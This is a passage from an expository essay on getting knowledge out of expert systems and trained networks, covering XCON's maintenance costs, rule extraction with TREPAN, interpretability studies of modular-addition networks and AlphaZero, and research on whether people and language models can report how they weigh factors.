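| June 1980 | 772 |
| About 1981 | 1,000 |
| About 1983 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

By 1987, about half of XCON's rules, roughly 3,100, were changing every year. Soloway and colleagues considered XCON's performance satisfactory but reported that the program was becoming harder and harder to change.

Most members of Digital's first maintenance group were engineers who were not experts in artificial intelligence, and none of them knew the language XCON was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. The group had no time for Digital's second expert system, so the company had to train more staff. It eventually set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of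 an expert system.

Edward Feigenbaum later put the cost of maintaining XCON at $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars, at a meeting of expert-system pioneers recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018). If all the money had been spent on changing rules, each change would have cost about $870. Digital could afford this because XCON saved it $25 million a year, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of lecture notes from Middlesex University.

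Feigenbaum attributed the cost to continual changes in Digital's products. Someone would have had to revise the rules even if every expert could state them perfectly. Learning from examples would not have solved this problem either, because a program cannot learn from past orders how to install a part that nobody has ordered yet. Digital rewrote XCON in RIME, a new rule language designed to make changes easier.

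According to Richards, builders of traditional rule-based systems gave little thought to maintenance because they expected thorough analysis at the start to produce a complete model. This approach was especially unsuitable for a computer catalogue. Pathologists found ripple-down rules easy to maintain, but the meaning of a blood test probably changes much more slowly than a list of computer parts.

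### What the pioneers blamed

The people at the 2018 meeting, who had founded expert-system companies, worked for them or followed the industry, disagreed about why it had declined. Feigenbaum recalled that in 1987 he asked the president of Fujitsu's laboratories what message to take back to America, and the president answered, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Reid Smith, who had built expert systems at the oilfield company Schlumberger, suggested that getting knowledge into the system was most of the work and that the tools on sale had not helped much with it.

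Others blamed the hardware. Many expert systems ran on special workstations for the programming language Lisp. Fritz Kunze, whose company sold Lisp software, recalled at the Computer History Museum meeting that these machines cost about $100,000, too much for companies trying to sell software for them. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in the late 1980s as ordinary computers improved. But expensive hardware cannot be the whole explanation. Paul Harmon, who had published a newsletter about the industry, pointed out that sales of expert-system tools for personal computers and mainframes faded at about the same time.

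Ordinary business software was also hard to displace. Feigenbaum once tried to sell expert systems to the department that ran Shell's main computers, and its manager thought putting Lisp on them was crazy. At a tutorial in the mid-1980s, staff from the database company Oracle told Feigenbaum that they could simply put rules inside their own product. Gruber's contrast between expert systems and databases is too sharp, since some databases probably absorbed the useful part of expert systems.

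Harmon's own explanation was that few companies had ever needed a large expert system. Several of the old vendors later did well selling software for "business rules", which customers' staff copied from procedures already written in company rulebooks. He recalled that one bank had 300 people working on such rules. The vendors' later success is perhaps the best evidence for the bottleneck in this discussion, because much the same technology found buyers once nobody had to interview an expert. But it also fits Harmon's view that most customers wanted something simpler.

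These are memories from about thirty years later, and the founders had reasons to prefer some explanations. Several blamed poor chief executives, and two firmly rejected the idea that there had been no market. The companies' failure also makes the technology's decline look steeper than it was. Smith had reviewed three decades of applications presented at an industry conference and found fewer and fewer described as expert systems. He recalled Feigenbaum's explanation that expert systems had not gone away but were no longer innovative.

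The bottleneck seems to have been one of several serious problems. It raised the cost of a new system and made the industry depend on scarce specialists. Companies still paid when an expert's knowledge was valuable enough. Schlumberger, for example, built a program to interpret borehole measurements largely because its best interpreter was about to retire.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, started in 1984, kept entering knowledge by hand. Its aim was to give a computer common sense, such as the fact that people stay dead once they have died. Lenat expected that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. It grew to about 30 million statements, which took some $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. The trouble was that common sense has no obvious end, rather than that people were slow to state what they knew. If people entered all the statements, each person averaged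 about 60 per working day. Cyc never reached the stage where reading could replace manual entry. Lenat's company, Cycorp, stayed small and outlived most of the expert-system firms, but language models learned to discuss everyday matters by training on ordinary text.

### Waiting for data

Michalski and Michie had shown by the early 1980s that programs could learn good rules from examples. Engineers could have switched to machine learning then if the bottleneck had been the only obstacle. At the Computer History Museum meeting, Smith said the projects he had worked on never had enough labelled examples for modern methods.

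Feigenbaum compared an expert's knowledge to a gold bar and labelled examples to gold dust. Engineers in the 1980s wanted the bar, meaning all of the expert's rules and judgement in one piece. Feigenbaum recalled a program for interpreting lung tests that had 400 rules, based on roughly 215 cases. A physician had explained each diagnosis, and without those explanations the same number of cases would not have been enough. A modern learning program needs no explanations but might need 100,000 cases.

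The bottleneck had made learning from examples attractive, and it became practical when data and computing became cheap. The internet eventually supplied many of the examples, and graphics processors supplied the computing power. Translation programs learned from Canadian government documents, which exist in both English and French. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes a similar change in biology, where researchers turned to statistical methods in the 1990s and 2000s as genome sequencing produced enormous amounts of data. The paper also attributes the commercial success of machine learning to decades of investment in ways of collecting and storing data.

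### What experts still supply

A learning program does not need experts to state rules, but it usually needs them for other work. The soybean program depended on pathologists for its descriptors and diagnoses. Modern networks need less help with descriptors because they can work directly from the pixels in a photograph or the words in a document. Improving the descriptors can help more than improving the rules. In Schlumberger's borehole program, the largest improvement came from better software for turning the raw signals into features that the rules could use.

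Someone still has to provide the right answers. A network that recognises skin cancer learns from pictures that doctors have labelled. Language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, but people wrote that text, and some of it is textbooks and manuals in which experts state their rules. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that general methods relying on computation eventually beat those relying on human knowledge. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, asks whose knowledge this argument is about. Language models don't rely on rules written by their makers, but they do depend on what millions of other people have written.

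More recently, developers have asked experts for scoring guides. HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI released in 2025, contains 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. A criterion might award points for telling the user to call an ambulance. Developers can also use such guides to train a model by rewarding answers that score well. The experts are stating rules again, but these rules describe a good answer rather than how to reach it. They are probably easier to state, although an expert can forget a criterion just as a surgeon can forget a step.

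Denny Brown, another pioneer, compared machine learning to the training of chick sexers, and said that neither the network nor the expert can explain the decision. But Biederman and Shiffrar had described much of the sexers' skill on one sheet of paper. Other researchers hoped to find similar rules for what a neural network had learned, a task called rule extraction.

### Gallant's connectionist expert systems

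In *Connectionist Expert Systems* (1988), the computer scientist Stephen Gallant proposed replacing the rule base with a neural network trained on examples. ("Connectionist" was then the usual word for neural-network research.) Like an expert system, his program MACIE still asked the user for missing information and could justify a conclusion with an if-then rule.

To find such a rule, MACIE looked for a few known facts that were enough to settle the conclusion. Suppose that a network recommends a drug if its total score is above zero, and that four symptoms have weights of 5, 3, 2 and 1. Each weight is added to the score if the symptom is present and subtracted if it is absent. The first symptom adds 5, but the other three could outweigh it by subtracting 6. The first two add 8 and the others can subtract only 3, so MACIE could tell the user that the drug is right if the first two symptoms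 are present.

This rule is always true of the network, but it justifies only one decision. A large network may need an enormous number of such rules to cover all its decisions. Explanations are also harder to follow when the network has intermediate units, because the conclusion depends on quantities with no agreed medical name.

### TREPAN: questioning the network

Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin avoided the weights altogether. Their program TREPAN, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), treats the network as an oracle, a source of answers that it can consult as often as it likes. It builds a decision tree from those answers, much as ID3 built trees from chess positions:

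1. TREPAN runs the network on all the training cases and replaces the correct answers with the network's own. The tree will therefore learn the network's mistakes too.
2. It looks for the question that best separates the network's "yes" cases from its "no" cases. The question can involve several conditions, such as whether at least two of three symptoms are present.
3. Each answer leads to a new branch. If too few training cases reach a branch, TREPAN makes up more that fit it and runs the network on them.
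4. It next extends the branch where a further question could do most to raise fidelity, which is one that many cases reach and where the tree often disagrees with the network.
5. It stops when the branches are nearly uniform or the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

The third step gives TREPAN a large advantage over anyone interviewing a person. An ordinary learning program has fewer cases to work with as its tree grows, but TREPAN can have the network classify thousands of invented ones. Jacobsen could hardly have diagnosed a thousand imaginary soybean plants for each branch of a tree. The invented cases may be unrealistic, however, and the tree may then include questions that only help it match the network's answers on cases that would never matter in practice.

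Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems. One was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene, and another was to recognise stretches that code for proteins. For comparison, they trained C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3, directly on the correct answers. The table gives rounded averages.

| Problem | Network's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity | Questions in TREPAN's tree | C4.5's accuracy | Questions in C4.5's tree |
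|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 85% | 82% | 94% | 12 | 71% | 18 |
| Promoters | 91% | 88% | 86% | 9 | 84% | 11 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94% | 91% | 92% | 10 | 90% | 155 |
| Party of a member of Congress, from votes | 92% | 91% | 96% | 11 | 89% | 20 |

TREPAN's trees were slightly less accurate than the networks but more accurate than the trees C4.5 learned without using a network. They were also smaller, although counting questions understates their size because one TREPAN question can contain several conditions. Craven and Shavlik judged readability by size and did not test whether people could use the trees.

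The promoter result shows why accuracy and fidelity need separate measurements. The network was wrong in about 9% of cases and the tree in about 12%, but they disagreed in 14%. There were only two possible answers, so whenever they disagreed, one of them was right. In about 6% of all cases, therefore, the tree was right and the network was wrong. The tree failed to reproduce more than half of the network's mistakes, so it would be a poor guide to when the network was likely to fail.

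### Fidelity against readability

A tree can gain fidelity by becoming harder to read. Suppose, for example, that a network decides on loans using four yes-or-no facts about each applicant, so there are 16 possible kinds of applicant. It gives 2 points for a steady job and 1 point each for owning a home, having savings and having a clean credit record, and it approves anyone with at least 3 points. The person extracting the rules can see only the network's decisions.

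| Extracted tree | Questions | Kinds of applicant on which it matches the network |
|---|---|---|
| Approve anyone with a steady job | 1 | 14 of 16 (87.5%) |
| The same, but check that people with jobs have at least one other strength, asking about each in turn | 4 | 15 of 16 (93.75%) |
| The same, but also approve people without jobs who have all three other strengths | 7 | 16 of 16 (100%) |

The first tree is easy to remember, but it is always wrong about how the network treats applicants who have no job but have a home, savings and a clean record. If such applicants are rare, the tree's fidelity on real applicants could still be 99%. A bank that used the tree to check whether its network treated retired people fairly could be badly misled.

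The last tree is exact but takes seven questions to express a simple points system. Three are enough if a question can count strengths, as TREPAN's can: whether the applicant has a job, then whether they have at least one of the other strengths or all three. Part of the trade-off therefore comes from the format, as Gaines found when he rewrote a chess tree as a rule with exceptions. But some networks may have learned something that has no short description in any format.

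The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to the whole approach. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation that matches a network 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and that a perfectly faithful one would make the network unnecessary. She recommends training a readable model instead, which she says is often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful measurements. Her argument is strong for loans and medical risk scores, but it helps less with photographs and language, where nobody has a readable model that performs nearly as well as a large network.

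### Rule extraction in 2025 and 2026

TREPAN's approach still suits networks that make decisions from a table of facts, such as those used for loans, but it transfers poorly to language models. TREPAN can generate a heart patient by choosing a plausible age and blood pressure. Words chosen at random are nonsense, though, and a model's replies to nonsense reveal little about how it handles real requests. A language model also has far more possible answers than "yes" and "no".

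Researchers have therefore tried extracting rules for small parts of a model. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues wrote rules for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network, in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. One kind of rule links earlier words to a likely next word. For example, after a Canadian city and the word "speaks", the next word is likely to be "English". Another kind covers exceptions, such as Montreal. For most of the features they studied, around 100 rules of the first kind gave a good description. That is a lot to read for one feature, and newer models are much larger.

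Some engineers instead keep explicit rules beside the network. Feigenbaum recalled that the head of Mobileye, which makes cameras for self-driving cars, did not think a learned system was safe enough by itself and employed 600 people to write rules. King argues that AI systems for science should likewise combine neural networks with logic and formal records. People can read the explicit part of such a system but need another way to find out what the network has learned. To do this, many researchers now study the computations inside networks rather than fitting rules to the networks' answers.

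## Modular addition and AlphaZero: procedures read from inside trained networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside a network, whereas TREPAN used only the network's answers. They look for the computations that produce a network's behaviour, then alter those computations to check that the behaviour changes as expected. They need no one's account of the method, but they must recognise what they find. They have recovered almost the whole procedure from a small network that adds numbers. They have also recovered ideas from the chess program AlphaZero that grandmasters seem able to learn from examples, but no procedure for choosing a move.

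### Adding on a clock

In modular addition, the count starts again from zero whenever it reaches a fixed number called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With a modulus of 113, 60 + 70 equals 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to do modular addition. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement called grokking.

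A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more. That rule matches the trained network's outputs almost perfectly, but the network uses a different method. Researchers have since asked a language model how it adds, but nobody could ask this network because it outputs only a number.

The network places all the numbers from 0 to 112 around each of several circles, and each circle has its own frequency *k*. Moving up by one number means going *k*/113 of the way round, so the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network stores this position as two coordinates, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*).

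To add *a* and *b*, it has to add their angles. It can do this by multiplying coordinates, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The circle takes care of the remainder, because 113 steps always make a whole number of turns and 130 lands in the same place as 17. The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

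cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

The score is 1 if *c* is the right answer and lower for any other.

At frequency 14, for example, 60 is at 156.1° and 70 is at 242.1°. The first identity gives (−0.914 × −0.468) − (0.405 × −0.884) = 0.786, and the second gives 0.618. These are the coordinates of the point at 38.2°, the position of 17.

With only one circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 25 is 3.2° away from the correct answer, 17, and scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies. The table shows the result for 60 + 70 if all five count equally, which is only roughly true of the real network.

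| Possible answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The answer 25 does well at three frequencies but fails at the other two.

### Checking the method by changing the network

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the network's weights and internal activity rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. The waves had a handful of frequencies, which suggested that the network represented the numbers as points on circles. But a pattern in the weights might not affect the answers, so the researchers also altered the network and compared its loss, a measure of error, with the original value of 0.00000024.

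| Change to the network | Effect on loss |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with wave formulas | 3% higher |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the final scores | 70% lower |
| Keep only the ten combinations of neurons that carry the sum's coordinates | 50% lower |
| Remove those ten combinations and keep the rest | rises to 5.27, worse than guessing |

Removing any one of the five frequencies also raised the loss significantly. No interview with an expert allows a test like this, because an engineer could ask a physician to ignore a symptom but could not be sure the physician had done so.

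The researchers used the same approach to follow the network's training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. The circular method then developed gradually, well before accuracy on new pairs improved, and the memorised answers faded between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes. The network thus moved from cases to a general method, which most managers of the simulated sugar factory never did. It made this change only when training included a penalty for large weights or something similar.

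### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that similar networks could learn what looked like a different method from the one Nanda and colleagues described. They called the earlier method the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

In the Pizza method, the network takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 each add up to 4, and their halfway points all lie on the line from 2 to 8. Every possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line, or pizza slice, that contains the halfway point.

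The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The networks reduced this problem by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept just one of a network's six circles, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles and 100% with all six.

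The Pizza method appeared when the researchers switched off most of the network's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each input contributes. In one such network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Many other networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did.

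High fidelity can fail to identify a procedure. Clock and Pizza networks, for example, both gave perfect answers, so comparing their answers could not have shown which procedure each one used.

Later work has made the distinction between the Clock and the Pizza less certain. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) analysed 703 networks and re-examined two published by Zhong and colleagues, one of each type. In both of these, the first layer of neurons received the halfway points of the Pizza. The paper concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". This conclusion depends on each neuron's input being close to a sum of two waves, one for each number, which was true of the networks studied.

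If the later researchers are right, Nanda and colleagues correctly described how the network represents its inputs and scores its answers, but not how it computes the scores from those representations. Their interventions had supported the whole account. Replacing 433 neurons with formulas had raised the loss by only 3%, yet the later researchers prefer different formulas for those neurons. A successful replacement shows that a formula is close enough to work, but other formulas may work too.

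McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, give a more general description that covers both versions of the method, and compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, a number below 91 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If these are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. The modulus 113 is prime and cannot be split up like this, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a rough group. At frequency 14, for example, 17 and 25 fall in the same group. The right answer is the only number that belongs to every group. The number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, which the researchers confirmed by training networks on many different moduli.

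### How complete the explanation is

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that earlier researchers had described what went into the main layer of neurons and what came out, but not how the layer turned one into the other. Zhong and colleagues had simply run the layer on every possible input.

Yip and colleagues found that in Pizza networks the layer estimates the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, and the total area gives the score for a possible answer. When they tested every input, the network's total differed from the exact area by only 3% to 5%.

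Yip and colleagues then measured how much they had understood by trying to guarantee this accuracy from the weights alone, without running the network on every input. They reasoned that a good explanation should provide a short proof that the network works, and a better one should provide a stronger guarantee with less computation. They could guarantee only that the error was below a limit, which ranged from 48% to 70% depending on the frequency. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and the researchers had no quick way to show that these errors largely cancel out. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) takes the same approach to related tasks.

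They also trained 151 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of them, every neuron used the same main frequency for its input and output, as the explanation requires. For 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks, the errors were below 10%.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) sets out formal conditions that an explanation should meet. The original account by Nanda and colleagues met them, but a simplified version of the network's intermediate values did not fully reproduce the network's behaviour.

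Whether a network looks understandable also depends on the mathematics researchers use to analyse it. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use a large, untidy mixture of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they looked this way because researchers had analysed them with a tool suited to addition. If the modulus is prime, every number except zero is a power of one well-chosen number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. With a modulus of 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. Reordering the numbers by exponent showed that the networks were again adding on circles.

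Modular addition is a nearly ideal subject for this research because every input has a known answer, the network is tiny, and the mathematics is centuries old. Even so, Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work, and specialists were still revising the details almost three years later.

### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or advice. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses both to explore possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked in the network for ideas that strong players do not already have.

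They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had searched. The network represents every position along a line as a list of numbers, 16,384 of them in one of the layers they studied.

To find a concept, the researchers looked for a direction in the network's internal activity, defined by a set of weights. They sought the smallest weights that kept the chosen line ahead of a worse line at every step, which leaves most of the weights at zero. In an invented example with three numbers, suppose that two positions on the chosen line give (1, 6, 2) and (3, 7, 2), while those on the worse line give (4, 2, 2) and (1, 3, 2). With a weight of 1 on the second number and 0 on the others, the chosen line scores 6 and 7 and the worse line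 scores 2 and 3.

Each direction was a candidate concept with no name or description. To learn what a direction meant, the researchers collected other positions in which it separated AlphaZero's choice from worse ones. They called these positions prototypes and later used them as the grandmasters' puzzles.

Many of the directions were useless or already familiar to people, so the researchers applied two filters. One tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on some of the prototypes, and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same early version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

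The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's direction from patterns in the network's activity, using grandmasters' games as input in one test and AlphaZero's own games in the other. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. A concept that passes is unusual in human games, but players might still know it and seldom have a reason to use it.

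### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all with world championship titles, took part in the study. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

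| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

(The published table gives the last player's final score as 7 out of 15. But it also reports a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits 7 out of 16, as does the 44% in the 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.)

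All four players improved, though the first accounts for nearly half of the gain. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That error seems too small, because eight gains and two losses, all in whole puzzles, would give a standard error of at least 0.32 if the concepts are independent. The improvement may still be significant, but by a much narrower margin.

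The study had no control group, so it does not show that the players learned these particular concepts. They may instead have got used to the puzzles, or noticed that the natural move was usually wrong and looked for a stranger one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible to it, because they already look for unexpected moves. The new puzzles may also have been easier by chance. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random, but four puzzles per concept are too few to even out differences in difficulty.

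The researchers had controlled for this kind of general improvement when they trained the early version of AlphaZero, by giving it random positions for comparison. A similar test with people could have one group of grandmasters study the prototypes while another studied equally surprising moves from AlphaZero's games that were unrelated to the concepts. If both groups improved equally, the concepts would have contributed nothing.

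### What the players could say

The researchers asked the players to summarise their thinking at each stage, and the players made intelligent comments about individual moves. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves its queen back to d2, a quiet square. A grandmaster called this "a useful move as it stops Ne4 and protects f4" and then explained a later pawn advance, despite finding it unnatural. The preprint also reports that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another that they judged to be better.

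None of these comments defines a concept. The descriptions in the paper come from the researchers, who warn that they may not capture the concepts fully. They describe one concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces, a description that would fit many good chess moves.

In one of the concept's two published examples, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop so that Black advances a pawn, then retreats the bishop to a square it could have reached immediately. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, and a later queen sacrifice works only because of that weakness. The other is the quiet queen move. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not clear exactly what the two examples have in common. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

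The players might have been able to say more if asked. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept, so they had no chance to compare the examples and look for a rule. Shanks and St. John suggested having a learner teach a partner, which would suit this case well. A grandmaster could write advice for a colleague to use on new puzzles.

The grandmasters were in much the same position as Roycroft, who learned part of an endgame from a table that listed the best moves without reasons. Schut and colleagues made the task easier by choosing examples that showed the same concept. This let them avoid putting the concepts into words, which they regarded as a separate challenge.

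Human chess terms may describe only part of what such networks compute. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers but only 50% to 65% from its deeper layers. The deeper layers may contain concepts that people lack, or familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect.

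The two cases produced different kinds of knowledge. Anyone with a pocket calculator could use the formulas for modular addition to do any sum by the network's method. But mastering all 13 chess concepts would still leave a player with no rule for when to apply them, and the player would need their own chess skill for everything else. The concepts resemble what a good coach teaches through exercises. They may be more useful to people than the addition procedure, since people already know how to add.

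### Networks turned into programs

Other researchers want to produce programs that people can read and run. The strongest result so far is in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026). RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The researchers trained small networks on tasks with exact rules and automatically recovered programs from them. When a network could handle longer inputs than it had seen in training, they often recovered a short program that behaved like the network.

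These were ordinary networks, which makes the result more impressive than that of *Weights to Code* (2026), whose method depends on a transformer designed to be easy to translate. But in both cases a short program for the task already existed, and there may be no short program for much of what a large network does.

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) applies the idea to individual parts of full-scale language models. The researchers wrote programs that imitated attention heads, the units that determine which earlier words the model draws on, and put them into the model in place of the heads. They could replace a substantial fraction of the attention patterns this way without greatly changing the model's behaviour. Replacing a head with a program is a stricter test than checking whether a description of the head sounds right. However, the method covers only attention and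 leaves out the layers of neurons, which Yip and colleagues found hardest to explain even in a tiny network.

### Findings about the world

A network trained on scientific data might have learned something scientists do not know. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) describes an attempt to extract such knowledge from scGPT, a network trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. An automated search tested dozens of hypotheses about the network's internal structure against standards fixed in advance. It found an arrangement that follows the development of blood cells, and the researchers turned this into a compact algorithm that works without the rest of the network. They believe it is the first competitive algorithm extracted from a large general-purpose network in this way. In *Glyph* (2026), Holland, Kumar and colleagues take a similar approach to medical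 records and images, looking for features inside clinical networks that might point to unknown signs of disease.

*From Observation to Insight* (2026) objects that interpretability explains the model rather than the world. Ordinary training rewards a network for predicting well, which it can do in ways unrelated to the real causes. For example, the circles in the addition network are a discovery about that network, but they are not evidence of how people add.

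The objection is right about what an analysis can prove alone, but a scientist can still use the result as a lead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) proposes treating a mechanism found in a network as a precise hypothesis about the subject, then testing it with new data or experiments that do not involve the network. Chess players can easily test an idea by trying it against a strong program. Testing a claim about how blood cells develop requires new laboratory measurements of cells.

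## Stockbrokers and language models: asking a decision-maker how it decides

Specialists took years to find out how one tiny network adds, and nobody could ask the network. A language model can answer a question about how it does a task in a few seconds, but the answer is useful only if it is true. Psychologists have long had the same problem with people. One way they check a person's account is to calculate from the person's decisions how much each factor counted, then compare the result with what the person says. Researchers have now made this comparison with language models.

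### Recovering a person's weights

The researcher first collects a person's judgements of many cases, all described by the same factors. A linear regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the judgements. *Determinants of linear judgment*, a review of such studies, gives the equation, which in simplified notation is

*Y* = *β*₁*X*₁ + *β*₂*X*₂ + … + *β*ₖ*X*ₖ + *ε*

*Y* is the judgement, each *X* is a factor, each *β* is the weight the person gives that factor, and *ε* is the part of the judgement that the weights don't explain. Ben-David and Mandel fitted this kind of equation to students' grades, but used it to predict new grades rather than to check what the students said about their weights.

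Suppose a stockbroker rates the prospects of eight companies from 0 to 100, knowing only whether each company's earnings, dividend and trading volume are high or low. The ratings here are invented.

| Company | Earnings | Dividend | Trading volume | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | high | high | 77 |
| 2 | high | high | low | 68 |
| 3 | high | low | high | 58 |
| 4 | high | low | low | 57 |
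| 5 | low | high | high | 43 |
| 6 | low | high | low | 42 |
| 7 | low | low | high | 32 |
| 8 | low | low | low | 23 |

The four companies with high earnings have an average rating of 65, and the other four average 35, so high earnings add 30 points to the rating. The same calculation gives 15 points for a high dividend and 5 for high trading volume. Every combination appears exactly once, so a regression would give the same three numbers. The fitted weights are 60%, 30% and 10% of the total.

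The researcher then asks the broker to divide 100 points among the factors by how much each one counted. The usual measure of self-knowledge is the correlation between these stated weights and the fitted ones. A broker who answers 30, 50 and 20 gets a correlation of 0.22. One who answers 40, 30 and 30 gets 0.92, despite tripling the importance of trading volume and understating that of earnings by a third. The correlation can therefore be high even when the stated weights are wrong.

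### Thirteen stockbrokers

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studied judgement, first analysed two stockbrokers who rated the growth potential of shares using 11 factors. In *Analyzing the expert judge* (1969), he found that both brokers often combined factors in a way that an equation adding them up would not capture, because the effect of one factor depended on another.

A larger study followed in 1972, when Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman, in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, proposed the method for describing how investment experts use information. Newell and Shanks (2014) summarise the results in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. Thirteen professional stockbrokers judged shares on eight factors, and their stated weights correlated only 0.34 with the weights fitted to their judgements. The brokers disagreed so much that each of the eight factors was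 the most important one for at least one broker. They also overstated the importance of some factors relative to their actual judgements. Other early studies found the same pattern, in which people overstate minor factors and understate major ones.

The study's 13 brokers differ in experience, but they are too few to provide a good test of Waterman's paradox. With a sample that size, a correlation between experience and self-knowledge would have to exceed about 0.55 in either direction to be statistically significant. Slovic and colleagues asked readers to treat the experiment as an illustration of the method because they had so few brokers and such a limited set of cases.

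### Recognising one's own weights

The low correlation may also be weaker evidence about the brokers' self-knowledge than it seems. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that these studies compare two reconstructions of the same judgement, one by a statistician and one by the judge. Either could be wrong. A broker who considers dividends only when earnings are poor might describe this correctly in words but be unable to express it by dividing up 100 points.

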